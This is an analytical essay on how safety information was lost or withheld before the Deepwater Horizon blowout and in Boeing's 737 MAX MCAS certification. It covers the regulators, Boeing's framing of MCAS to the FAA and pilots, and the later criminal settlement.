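People on the rig knew some of this. The trouble with the valves happened there, and they had telephoned Houston about it the day before. Morel was also aboard for part of the time. But BP's onshore team never put the list together for the well site leaders or the crew and told them that this cement was more likely to fail than most. Each item might seem tolerable to someone who knew only that one.

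It is uncertain how much a warning would have helped. Bartlit's team thought the crew would probably have dismissed any talk of bad cement once the test had apparently succeeded. A warning before the test might have mattered more. The team believed that people on the rig assumed the cement was good and kept looking for explanations until they found one that fitted. If they had heard that the cement was doubtful, they would have had less reason to look for an explanation like the bladder effect.

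Help was also available on the rig. O'Bryan and another senior BP engineer, David Sims, were aboard that afternoon in a group of visiting executives. The group toured the crowded drill shack during the test, and a Transocean executive who noticed that the crew seemed confused asked two of his managers to stay behind. The well site leaders did not consult O'Bryan or Sims. In Houston, BP held meetings in a room with screens showing live data from the well.

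### The telephone call

Shortly before 9 p.m., about an hour after the test ended, Mark Hafle called the rig from Houston to see how the work was going. Vidrine told him that the crew had had problems with the negative pressure test but had resolved them, and he may have mentioned the 1,400 psi. Hafle had the well's data on his monitor and could have seen the recorded pressures himself. Bartlit's team recorded this call but also stated several times that nobody on the rig appeared to have called shore about the test, which may be strictly true because Hafle placed the call.

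Hafle also had reason for concern because he had spoken to Kaluza about the procedure that afternoon and had come away with the impression that Kaluza was not clear about how to do the test. After the evening call, Hafle therefore knew most of what anyone needed to know. The first explosion came at 9:49 p.m.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board looked at why nothing came of the conversation between Hafle and Vidrine. Hafle had no authority over Vidrine. His role was to give advice, and neither man expected him to check Vidrine's decisions. They were discussing the next steps in closing up the well, and the pressure test came up in passing. Hafle said afterwards that he could not have told from the data whether the well was flowing, because he did not know what the crew was doing. He criticised the contractor responsible for monitoring the well, although he had the same data and software as the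 contractor's employee on the rig, who did not know everything the crew was doing either.

Someone ashore did hear about the test, so a rule requiring people to call, which BP has since apparently adopted, would not be enough on its own. Several BP managers told Bartlit's team that they would have insisted on more testing had the well site leaders called them. The team found this self-serving but believable, given how quickly everyone rejected the bladder effect after the accident. Yet the one conversation that did take place led to no such demand. Perhaps Hafle never heard the pressure reading, and people are less likely to ask questions when a colleague says that a problem has been resolved. As with the foam test that BP received and did not act on, BP learned that there was a problem but not how serious it was. A compulsory call would help only if the person ashore must ask for the readings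 and has the power to stop the work.

### The Minerals Management Service

The regulator had even less information. In April 2010 the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that then oversaw offshore drilling, had no rule requiring a negative pressure test on any well. Three days before the blowout, Morel could not find such a rule and asked his colleagues whether one existed. The agency also did not require BP to report its cement tests or disclose that it was using foamed cement, so the agency would not ordinarily have seen Halliburton's laboratory results.

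One MMS engineer in the New Orleans office reviewed several hundred drilling permits a year. On 16 April BP asked to set the final cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, three times as deep as the rules allowed, and explained why in 40 words. The day before, BP's Hafle had written, "I really don't think [MMS] will approve deep surface plug." The agency approved it in less than 80 minutes, according to the timeline from Bartlit's team. The engineer had spoken to BP, which said it needed the depth to install a device that locks the casing in place. He admitted he had no training in such devices. The dangerous part of the plan was that the crew would remove so much mud while relying on one barrier, and neither he nor the regulations addressed this.

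Agency staff had also recognised risks in some features of the Macondo design but said nothing, because they saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules. One said that if he recommended a design, he might be held responsible if it went wrong. Earlier that week the agency had approved three applications that listed a cement volume of 26 barrels, although BP planned to pump 60.

After the approval, BP changed the plan again. On the morning of 20 April its engineers decided to run the test partway through replacing the mud, instead of beforehand, and chose not to tell the regulator. Hafle noticed the discrepancy and called the rig, and Kaluza woke Morel to ask about it. Morel explained that the team onshore had decided to "deviate". BP's engineers have said that they did not need new approval because the new version was the more rigorous test. But in 2006 BP had sought approval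 for a similar change on another well. By that standard, BP knowingly withheld something it owed the regulator, which is closer to concealment than anything else in the episode. I doubt this affected the outcome, since the regulator had no rule on the test and so had little basis for objecting.

### What changed afterwards

The government replaced the Minerals Management Service, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement now regulates offshore safety. New rules addressed the most obvious gap by requiring negative pressure tests and making companies submit their procedures and pass criteria in advance and keep the results.

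The new safety management rules also require operators to investigate serious incidents and to send the conclusions to similar facilities and to the appropriate people in their own organisation. But for near misses that could have had serious consequences, the facility's managers or the regulator decide whether to investigate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the rules in 2016 for leaving out relations between operators and contractors, and for not requiring companies to learn from incidents abroad or at other firms.

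If the Sedco 711 near miss had happened in American waters under the new rules, Shell, as the operator, would have had to circulate the findings within Shell. The rules put this duty on operators, so it would not have applied to Transocean, which had rigs at both wells. BP would still have depended on somebody choosing to tell it.

SafeOCS, a confidential system run by the government's Bureau of Transportation Statistics, is meant to give companies another way to report offshore near misses voluntarily. Confidentiality addresses one obstacle to reporting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes a process-safety consultant who said that companies fear punishment by the regulator, so they put what they learn from an incident under legal privilege.

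Fear of punishment does not explain every missing report. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, oil and gas flowed into the Macondo well for about 30 minutes before the Deepwater Horizon's crew noticed. Revette and Curtis were on duty then too. In its report, Transocean blamed abnormal pressure in the rock and listed no corrective actions. After a technical review, BP recommended better communication between the rig and Houston, but neither company investigated why the crew had been so slow to notice. BP's rules required an entry in its incident reporting system, but nobody made one. Guide, BP's team leader for the well, told the company's investigators that he had not known about the requirement.

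## Boeing 737 MAX: what the FAA's engineers were told about the flight-control software

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, its engineers did not understand a piece of software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The FAA was much better equipped than the Minerals Management Service, which had no rule on the test that should have exposed the bad cement at Macondo. The FAA had detailed rules on flight controls, nearly five years to study the aircraft, and an organisation of about 1,500 people inside Boeing that checked designs on its behalf.

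On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The flight-control software involved in both crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A faulty sensor set it off more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

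### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 1960s-era 737 sits close to the ground, so the larger engines would not fit in the old position, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the nose was already high, adding thrust raised it further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules require smooth handling.

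Boeing considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory, and chose the MCAS software instead. When the sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots and autopilots normally use the stabiliser to balance the aircraft so that it holds its course without constant force on the column. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevator cannot overcome it, however hard the pilots pull.

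The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS read only one at a time and never compared the two. A single false reading could therefore make it move the stabiliser as though the aircraft were close to a stall. If the pilots corrected the movement and the false reading continued, MCAS could move the stabiliser again. The FAA's review of the aircraft after the crashes (FAA, 2022) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue, the repeated commands as the second, and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser as the third.

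### The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people, and the FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. This practice is called delegated certification, and the FAA's formal name for the version Boeing used is Organization Designation Authorization.

After the crashes the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved. Staying closely involved was difficult at Boeing because the FAA office that oversaw the company had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, with two technical staff for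 each of Boeing's airliner programmes. That office had to examine whatever the FAA had not delegated and supervise the 1,500 people at Boeing who did the delegated work.

Boeing's delegated staff, whom the House committee calls authorized representatives, were supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the flying public before the company's. But Boeing employed them, and one of its vice-presidents ran the organisation they worked in. A representative with a problem had to try to solve it inside that organisation before involving the FAA's experts. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct calls to the FAA only about technical matters and only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and the representative then had to summarise the conversation for the organisation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought these layers might stop people from raising concerns freely.

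Its members also reported signs of undue pressure on the representatives working on the 737 MAX. DOT OIG (2020), a timeline of the certification by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, covers problems with delegation in the same years but describes them as not specific to this aircraft. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that these problems included undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. The two reviews therefore disagree on whether the pressure at Boeing affected the 737 MAX.

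The FAA first let Boeing's organisation accept about 40 per cent of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and delegated more as the work went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too. It is uncertain how much the FAA had delegated by the end. The joint review says that it delegated "a high percentage" of approvals, whereas The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* says that Boeing had final approval of everything.

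Delegation also affected which parts of the aircraft the FAA examined closely. The FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from an earlier model, according to the inspector general's second report, as quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing did not list MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Officials concentrated on what they considered high risks, including the larger engines and changes to the landing gear, according to Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

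### "An addition to Speed Trim"

Years earlier, Boeing employees had discussed how to describe MCAS to regulators. The older 737 already had a system called speed trim, which also moved the stabiliser automatically, and MCAS was technically part of it. In May 2013 a group working on the 737 MAX met to consider what to call the new function. The email summarising the meeting included a warning that emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An entry in Boeing's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost."

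The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and, according to the summary, to "communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim" externally. The plan was meant to avoid extra scrutiny from the FAA. The group asked an authorized representative, whose duty was to protect the FAA's interests, whether this was acceptable, and the representative agreed.

In a passage quoted by the House committee, the inspector general wrote that Boeing gave the FAA limited information in early briefings and presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would act only in limited conditions. Boeing also considered a warning light for MCAS failures but relied instead on the existing speed trim light, although a 2014 internal email described speed trim as "not all that reliable".

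In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's lawyers denied that the company had hidden anything. They wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name over many years, and had expressly called it new. About the 2013 meeting, they wrote that the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS and that its manager had agreed. The committee replied that the letter left out the other half of the recommendation, about what to say outside the company. It accepted that Boeing "did not hide MCAS from regulators" but objected to how Boeing had described it.

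### The change at low speed

Boeing designed the first version of MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and took its settings from a similar function on a military tanker based on the 767. This is partly why its engineers did not regard the software as new. During test flights, Boeing found that the 737 MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to ordinary low-speed flight. Air flows more slowly over the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) describes the result as a significant increase in the software's ability to lower the nose. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote in his covering letter to the FAA that a relatively benign system had become "a much more aggressive system".

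Boeing based its analysis of MCAS failures on Revision C of the software's requirements, which contained only the high-speed settings. Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The joint review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds needed no new analysis. A stabiliser movement of a given size does have more effect at higher speed, but the extension was meant to allow larger movements.

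Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Boeing's own chief project engineer, Michael Teal, did not know when he approved MCAS that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked for and got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Only some parts of the FAA knew about the change. Courthouse News, summarising the inspector general's timeline, reported that government staff involved in flight testing learned of the changes while the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Flight tests were an unreliable way to find out, because some of those in late 2016 still used the older, weaker version. The joint review found that the FAA staff who assessed pilot training, a separate group, were not fully aware of what MCAS did.

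Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to mention the low-speed extension, so the certification engineers could not learn of it from documents that might otherwise have informed them. According to the inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020), Boeing did not report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes. The flight-test staff knew that the software had changed, but nobody had given the certification engineers an analysis of what the change could do when a sensor failed, and Boeing had no such analysis.

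### The simulator test and the four-second assumption

Engineers grade each way that a system can fail as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the grade, the less likely the failure has to be. Boeing treated the loss of MCAS as minor, with a permitted probability of one in a thousand. It graded another MCAS failure as hazardous, for which the limit is one in ten million. The joint review examined how Boeing met that limit. The company multiplied the chance of the system failing by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. With that factor, the system itself could fail as often as one time in ten thousand and still meet the limit:

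1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The reviewers noted that this was not a standard industry method. The factor came from guidance that they thought was for choosing which flight tests to run.

Boeing counted on pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. It assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem in one second and react in three more. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by a little over one degree, at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would undo each movement before the next.

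The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The reviewers found no studies to support it. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even when the pilots expected the event. But manufacturers had to justify their assumption only if it gave pilots less than one second to recognise a problem, so Boeing did not have to defend its figure.

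In 2012, according to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a flight simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's hazard assessments attributed this to the aircraft flying too fast, which a pilot who reacted so slowly could not prevent. The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA, its customers or their pilots about the test result.

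One test pilot responded slowly, once, at the start of the programme. Boeing could reasonably have thought that most pilots would do better, and the software changed a good deal afterwards. But a test pilot should react faster than an airline pilot who has never heard of MCAS, so the result was a good reason to test the assumption with ordinary crews. Boeing designed no tests of how crews would cope with MCAS because it had not identified the software as needing them.

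The joint review's account of the paperwork suggests how the result could have stayed inside Boeing without anyone deciding to suppress it. The company sent the FAA only a summary of its hazard assessment and kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents called coordination sheets. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to begin its own test flights, too late for its engineers to influence the design. Vaughan's point about executive summaries applies here, but NASA's managers could have asked their own staff for the full file, whereas the FAA's engineers would have had to know that Boeing's file contained something worth asking for.

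Boeing also did not submit its analysis of combined failures, although European regulators had recommended that it do so. The worst case in that analysis was the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it never examined the simpler failure that set off MCAS in both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor.

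Engineers and an authorized representative at Boeing raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015, and in 2016 about false readings and whether pilots could counter repeated activations. According to the House committee, colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not adequately investigate the others. No rule specifically required Boeing to report them to the FAA, and neither the company nor the representative did. By the test set out at the beginning, this is the strongest evidence of a lost warning at Boeing, because people reached the alarming conclusion before the accidents and one of them was acting for the regulator.

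### Concealment or scattered information

The House committee's staff blamed a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and faulty assumptions by its engineers. They also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. They wrote that Boeing "intentionally sought" to keep MCAS from counting as a new function. Senator Richard Blumenthal, responding to the inspector general's second report, called Boeing's conduct "shameful concealment".

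The joint review's explanation is mostly structural. Its members concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that information about it was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. Boeing had submitted many of its documents as revisions to those for the previous 737, so the description of the software was spread among several of them, and nobody assessed MCAS as a whole. The rules made this worse. A manufacturer that changes an existing design must examine the change and whatever it affects, but not what could affect the change. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as before, so the process did not require anyone to examine the sensors and MCAS together.

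These explanations rest on different evidence. The joint review's members spent two weeks on Boeing's certification documents, heard briefings, and were not asked to judge anyone's motives. The House staff, who worked for one party, had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including internal emails, and interviewed the people who ran the programme. Responding to the inspector general's timeline, the committee's senior Republicans said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to reconsider.

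The evidence about the low-speed change supports the joint review. Boeing told some FAA staff about the change, which it is unlikely to have done if it had meant to hide it from the agency, and it had an engineering reason, though a poor one, for not repeating its analysis. The 2013 plan is much harder to excuse. The people at that meeting knew that the FAA might look harder at a new function, and they chose their description of MCAS to avoid that scrutiny. They did not hide the existence of MCAS, and they could truthfully say it was part of speed trim, but they meant to withhold a reason to take it seriously, which comes close to concealment as defined here.

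The plan's influence is harder to establish. No senior officials attended the meeting, and Boeing says employees later described MCAS to regulators as new. Still, the plan could succeed only because the FAA relied on Boeing to point out which systems mattered. A regulator that itself chose which systems to examine would have been less easily misled by a reassuring label.

The joint review's members believed it would have helped if the FAA's engineers had been fully informed about MCAS. Using the stabiliser to change how the column felt was new, and they thought the FAA would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. But another dispute over the same aircraft, described by the House committee, gives some reason to doubt that an objection to MCAS would have been enough. The FAA's specialists had the information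 in that case, and they objected that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable controlling the rudder. An expert panel agreed with them in January 2017, two months before certification, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's design, overruling at least 18 of the agency's own officials, 13 of them technical experts. Managers are entitled to do this, and the rudder cable played no part in either crash.

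### What the FAA did afterwards

In January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash, the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that this was the first time anyone had given them a full account of how it worked. According to a draft of the review quoted by the House committee, an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. The second crash came about two months after the review began, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States on 13 March.

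Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that both had followed the established process, but that limitations in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. House staff were more critical, concluding that a system needs repair if it can approve such an aircraft without breaking its own rules.

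The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency published a plan in May 2020 for acting on an official committee's advice about certification. In February 2021 the FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and gave dates for carrying them out. But AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the agency had not yet begun to base its supervision of delegated organisations on risk, and that Boeing's arrangements still did not give its delegated staff enough independence. A research guide from Union College, with entries up to February 2022, mentions one addition, a board that reviews a design a second time. The FAA used one when it recertified the 737 MAX and set up another for Boeing's 777X.

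Recertification also led to a dispute over how quickly pilots react. In a 20-month investigation ordered by the committee's Republican chairman, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when MCAS failed.

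## Boeing 737 MAX: what airlines and pilots were told

Most of the airlines and pilots flying the 737 MAX first learned of MCAS from a message that Boeing sent on 10 November 2018, twelve days after the Lion Air crash, according to the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. By then the aircraft had been carrying passengers for almost 18 months. Boeing had kept the software out of the pilots' manual with permission from an FAA group that did not know how much the software could do.

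### The group that set pilot training

The FAA's Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group decided what 737 MAX pilots had to learn. It belonged to a different branch of the agency from the engineers who decided whether the aircraft met the safety rules, and those engineers had no say over pilot training. A board from the group compared the MAX with the previous model, the 737 NG, and set the training that NG pilots needed before flying the MAX. Airlines built their courses on the board's report.

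The FAA divides such training into levels. Level A consists only of reading, and the FAA allows it only when safety would not suffer if a pilot skipped or forgot the material. Level B adds computer lessons, and the higher levels add simulator training.

The FAA's training group learned about the aircraft mainly from Boeing's technical pilots, who looked after manuals and training. Mark Forkner led the technical pilots working on the 737. The engineers who designed MCAS and the test pilots who flew it worked elsewhere in Boeing. The training group could hear of a change if Boeing's engineers told Forkner, or if FAA staff involved in flight testing told their colleagues in the group. Either way, the news had to pass from one part of an organisation to another. Some of the FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but the training group was never fully informed.

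At first the group did not accept what Boeing wanted. In May 2015 it wrote that several of the aircraft's systems would require simulator training, though MCAS was not among them. In the end it required no simulator training. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours.

### What simulator training would have cost Boeing

Boeing sold the 737 MAX on the promise that pilots would not need simulator training. It said so publicly in July 2014, more than two years before the FAA decided what training to require. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

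Boeing also had a financial stake in the decision. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the aircraft's first US customer. AirInsight (2020) quotes a House staff report's summary of the terms, under which Boeing had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Elsewhere, the staff report describes the terms differently, based on a letter from Southwest. In that version, Boeing owed $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the old and new models interchangeably, and had to refund training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator. This version is probably closer to the contract because it comes from one of the parties. If so, a simulator requirement would not by itself have cost Boeing the $1 million, but it would have made it harder to defend the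 claim that the two models were interchangeable.

Forkner's team worked to keep simulator training out of the requirements. In February 2015 he warned colleagues that it would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were too few simulators. After the FAA certified the aircraft, he talked one airline out of requiring simulator sessions for its pilots, and he later boasted of saving Boeing "a sick amount" of money. Bloomberg News reported in January 2020 that the airline was Lion Air.

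### Taking MCAS out of the manual

At first Boeing told at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on training, with two slides on the software. They explained that it would automatically push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold, and that it worked only near a stall and outside normal flight. Southwest did not pass this on to the pilots who flew the aircraft, and their union later sued Boeing for omitting MCAS from what it told pilots. Within Southwest, only the people who saw the slides knew about MCAS, and the description they had been given, though fair for the first version, was out of date by 2016.

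On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could delete the software from the manual and training documents. He argued that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning pilots would not notice it, and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed.

The House committee's staff found no evidence that anyone had told Forkner about the new version, although the timing looks damning. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme and approved the redesign, said he had not known Forkner was making the request. He and Teal both thought somebody should have told the technical pilots, but neither could say whether anyone had.

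In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the training board's report as well, and the FAA did. By then he had reason to doubt his own description of the software, a fact that became important in the criminal case.

Pilots had a stronger claim to know about MCAS than about most software on the aircraft, because Boeing's safety case relied on them to correct it if its single sensor failed. Leaving things out of a manual is not wrong in itself, since pilots cannot learn every function of an airliner's software and a manual that covered everything would go unread, as paperwork at NASA did. Boeing argued that a false activation of MCAS would look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser by itself. Pilots already knew to cut the motor's power with two switches, so in Boeing's view they did not need to know what had started it. But a false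 sensor reading also set off several unrelated warnings at once, which a runaway stabiliser does not.

### The bulletin and the directive

On 6 November, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the fault. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, and Boeing sent a longer message on 10 November.

| Date, November 2018 | Document | Described the repeated nose-down movement | Named MCAS | Mentioned Lion Air |
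|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Boeing's bulletin to operators and crews | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | FAA's emergency directive | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | Boeing's message to 737 customers | Yes | Yes | No |

In the bulletin, Boeing explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could move the stabiliser nose-down for up to ten seconds, and that the movement could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing told crews to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure. The FAA gave the same instruction and warned of "possible impact with terrain". Both listed possible symptoms, but neither presented them as a set of alarms that could all go off together.

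The bulletin also contained an obscure hint about another fault. The alert that should have shown when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017 but had not told airlines or the FAA.

An early draft of the FAA's directive named MCAS, but the agency took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, later explained that "introducing a new system name that did not exist in the aircraft documentation" might have confused crews in an emergency. He said the FAA wanted them to recognise a runaway stabiliser rather than try to work out what was wrong with MCAS. The name was missing from the documentation because the FAA had let Boeing remove it.

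Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, called the directive "clearly insufficient". She argued that pilots could not understand what the aircraft was doing without an explanation of MCAS, that the long list of symptoms did not point to any one fault, and that the FAA should have required training.

The second crash suggests that telling pilots the name MCAS might not have been enough. According to the preliminary report that Ethiopian investigators published in April 2019, the first officer called for the cutout switches and the crew used them, but they then could not move the stabiliser by hand. Shortly before the crash the electric motor was working again, evidently because the crew had switched it back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crew did reach the procedure in the directive, but too late,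 when the aircraft was already badly out of balance. Simulator practice would probably have helped them more than knowing the name MCAS.

By the definition used here, the FAA's deletion was closer to concealment than to structural secrecy, because someone in the agency had the information, knew that pilots might want it and decided to leave it out. The motive seems to have been to help crews.

### How airlines and unions found out

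Boeing sent the 10 November message in response to what it called "many requests for the same information" from airlines. The message gave a technical description of MCAS, including what triggered it and how far it moved the stabiliser. Newspapers reported the software's existence within 48 hours.

Airlines also failed to pass on information. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, and a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know that using them had saved the previous flight.

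On 27 November Boeing representatives met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines' 15,000 pilots. A Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. A union official answered, "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane." Boeing's representatives expected to finish a software fix in about six weeks.

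The union's president thanked the Boeing officials for being candid, but they did not mention the 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's pilots had responded too slowly to MCAS. The House staff could not tell whether the officials at the meeting knew about the test. Teal, who ran the engineering of the whole programme, did not know about it. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes the aviation journalist Christine Negroni, who said that MCAS appeared half a million times in Boeing's internal documents. Even so, the officials who met the pilots may not have known about the test result that pilots would most have wanted to see.

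### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

On 3 December 2018 FAA staff estimated how many more 737 MAXs would crash if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They used the agency's standard method for judging the risk from a known fault in a fleet, which combines how often the fault is likely to occur, how often it would lead to a crash, how many people would die, and how long the fleet will fly. They assumed that the emergency directive was in force and that one pilot in 100 would still fail to respond correctly to a false activation. For an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, including some people on the ground.

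The House committee's staff describe this as a fatal crash about every two years. That is the average over the fleet's whole life, and in early 2019 the fleet was much smaller. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019, and 387 aircraft were flying by March. A rough calculation, which spreads the 15 crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft each flying for 30 years, gives the expected number of crashes in the seven months before the fix:

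15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) × 387 × 7/12 ≈ 0.02

On the FAA's assumptions, there was roughly a 2 per cent chance of another crash before July. This helps to explain why officials thought they could wait, but it is still a very high risk for an airliner. The estimate assumed that one in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten had failed, the chance would have been about 20 per cent.

The FAA had little basis for the figure of one in 100. The test pilot's result would have made that figure much harder to defend, but the agency did not have the result because Boeing had not disclosed the test before certification. Boeing's failure to disclose it affected how the FAA judged the risk after the first crash.

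The staff presented the estimate on 11 December to a review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office. It is unclear who else saw it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House staff that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. The FAA refused to tell the committee who else had known about the analysis or to hand over its internal messages on the subject. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami told the committee's chairman that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". That is hard to reconcile with the estimate, but he could have said it honestly if he had never seen the figures.

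Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. When the FAA issued the directive, it had already concluded that the aircraft needed a design change. Bahrami defended keeping it flying in the meantime by saying that "pilots are part of the system". Airlines and pilots had to judge whether they were comfortable with that without having the estimate.

The training group was meanwhile starting to question what it had heard from Boeing. In January 2019 Boeing proposed Level A training, which involves only reading, for the revised MCAS. It wrote that its reasons for leaving the software out of the manual were still valid. On 1 March the chair of the FAA's training board agreed to consider the proposal, but reminded Boeing that it had presented MCAS as working "way" outside normal flight. The chair doubted that the change qualified for Level A. A simulator test of the proposal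 was planned for 13 March.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March. The next day the FAA told other countries that it had no data to act on. It grounded the 737 MAX on the day planned for the simulator tests.

Information stopped at several points inside the FAA: between the flight-test staff and the training group before certification, during the editing of the directive, and at or above the Seattle review board. Boeing was responsible for much of what the agency did not know, but not for these failures. An airline that relied on the FAA to pass on important information had no way to know that the agency had calculated how many crashes to expect.

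### Whether anyone deceived the training group

The strongest evidence of deliberate concealment is an exchange of messages between Forkner and a colleague on 15 November 2016. After finding MCAS operating at low speed in a 737 MAX simulator, Forkner wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it was not a lie, because no one had told them. Two months later, Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the training board's report, again saying that it worked only far outside normal flight.

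The messages support a structural explanation for the first request, in March 2016, but make the second request look deliberate. If Forkner did not know about the new version in March, he passed on an outdated description in good faith because Boeing's engineers had not updated him. By January 2017 he seems to have known that the description was wrong and that the FAA was relying on it.

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It suspended the case under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company admits the facts and accepts conditions, and prosecutors drop the charge if it complies. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the families of those who died. Most of the total was compensation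 to airlines.

The agreement also recorded that senior managers had not helped with the deception, and that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, working on airworthiness, about the wider use of MCAS. The crime Boeing admitted was therefore keeping one part of the FAA from learning something that other parts already knew, and the deception could hardly have worked if those parts had talked to each other.

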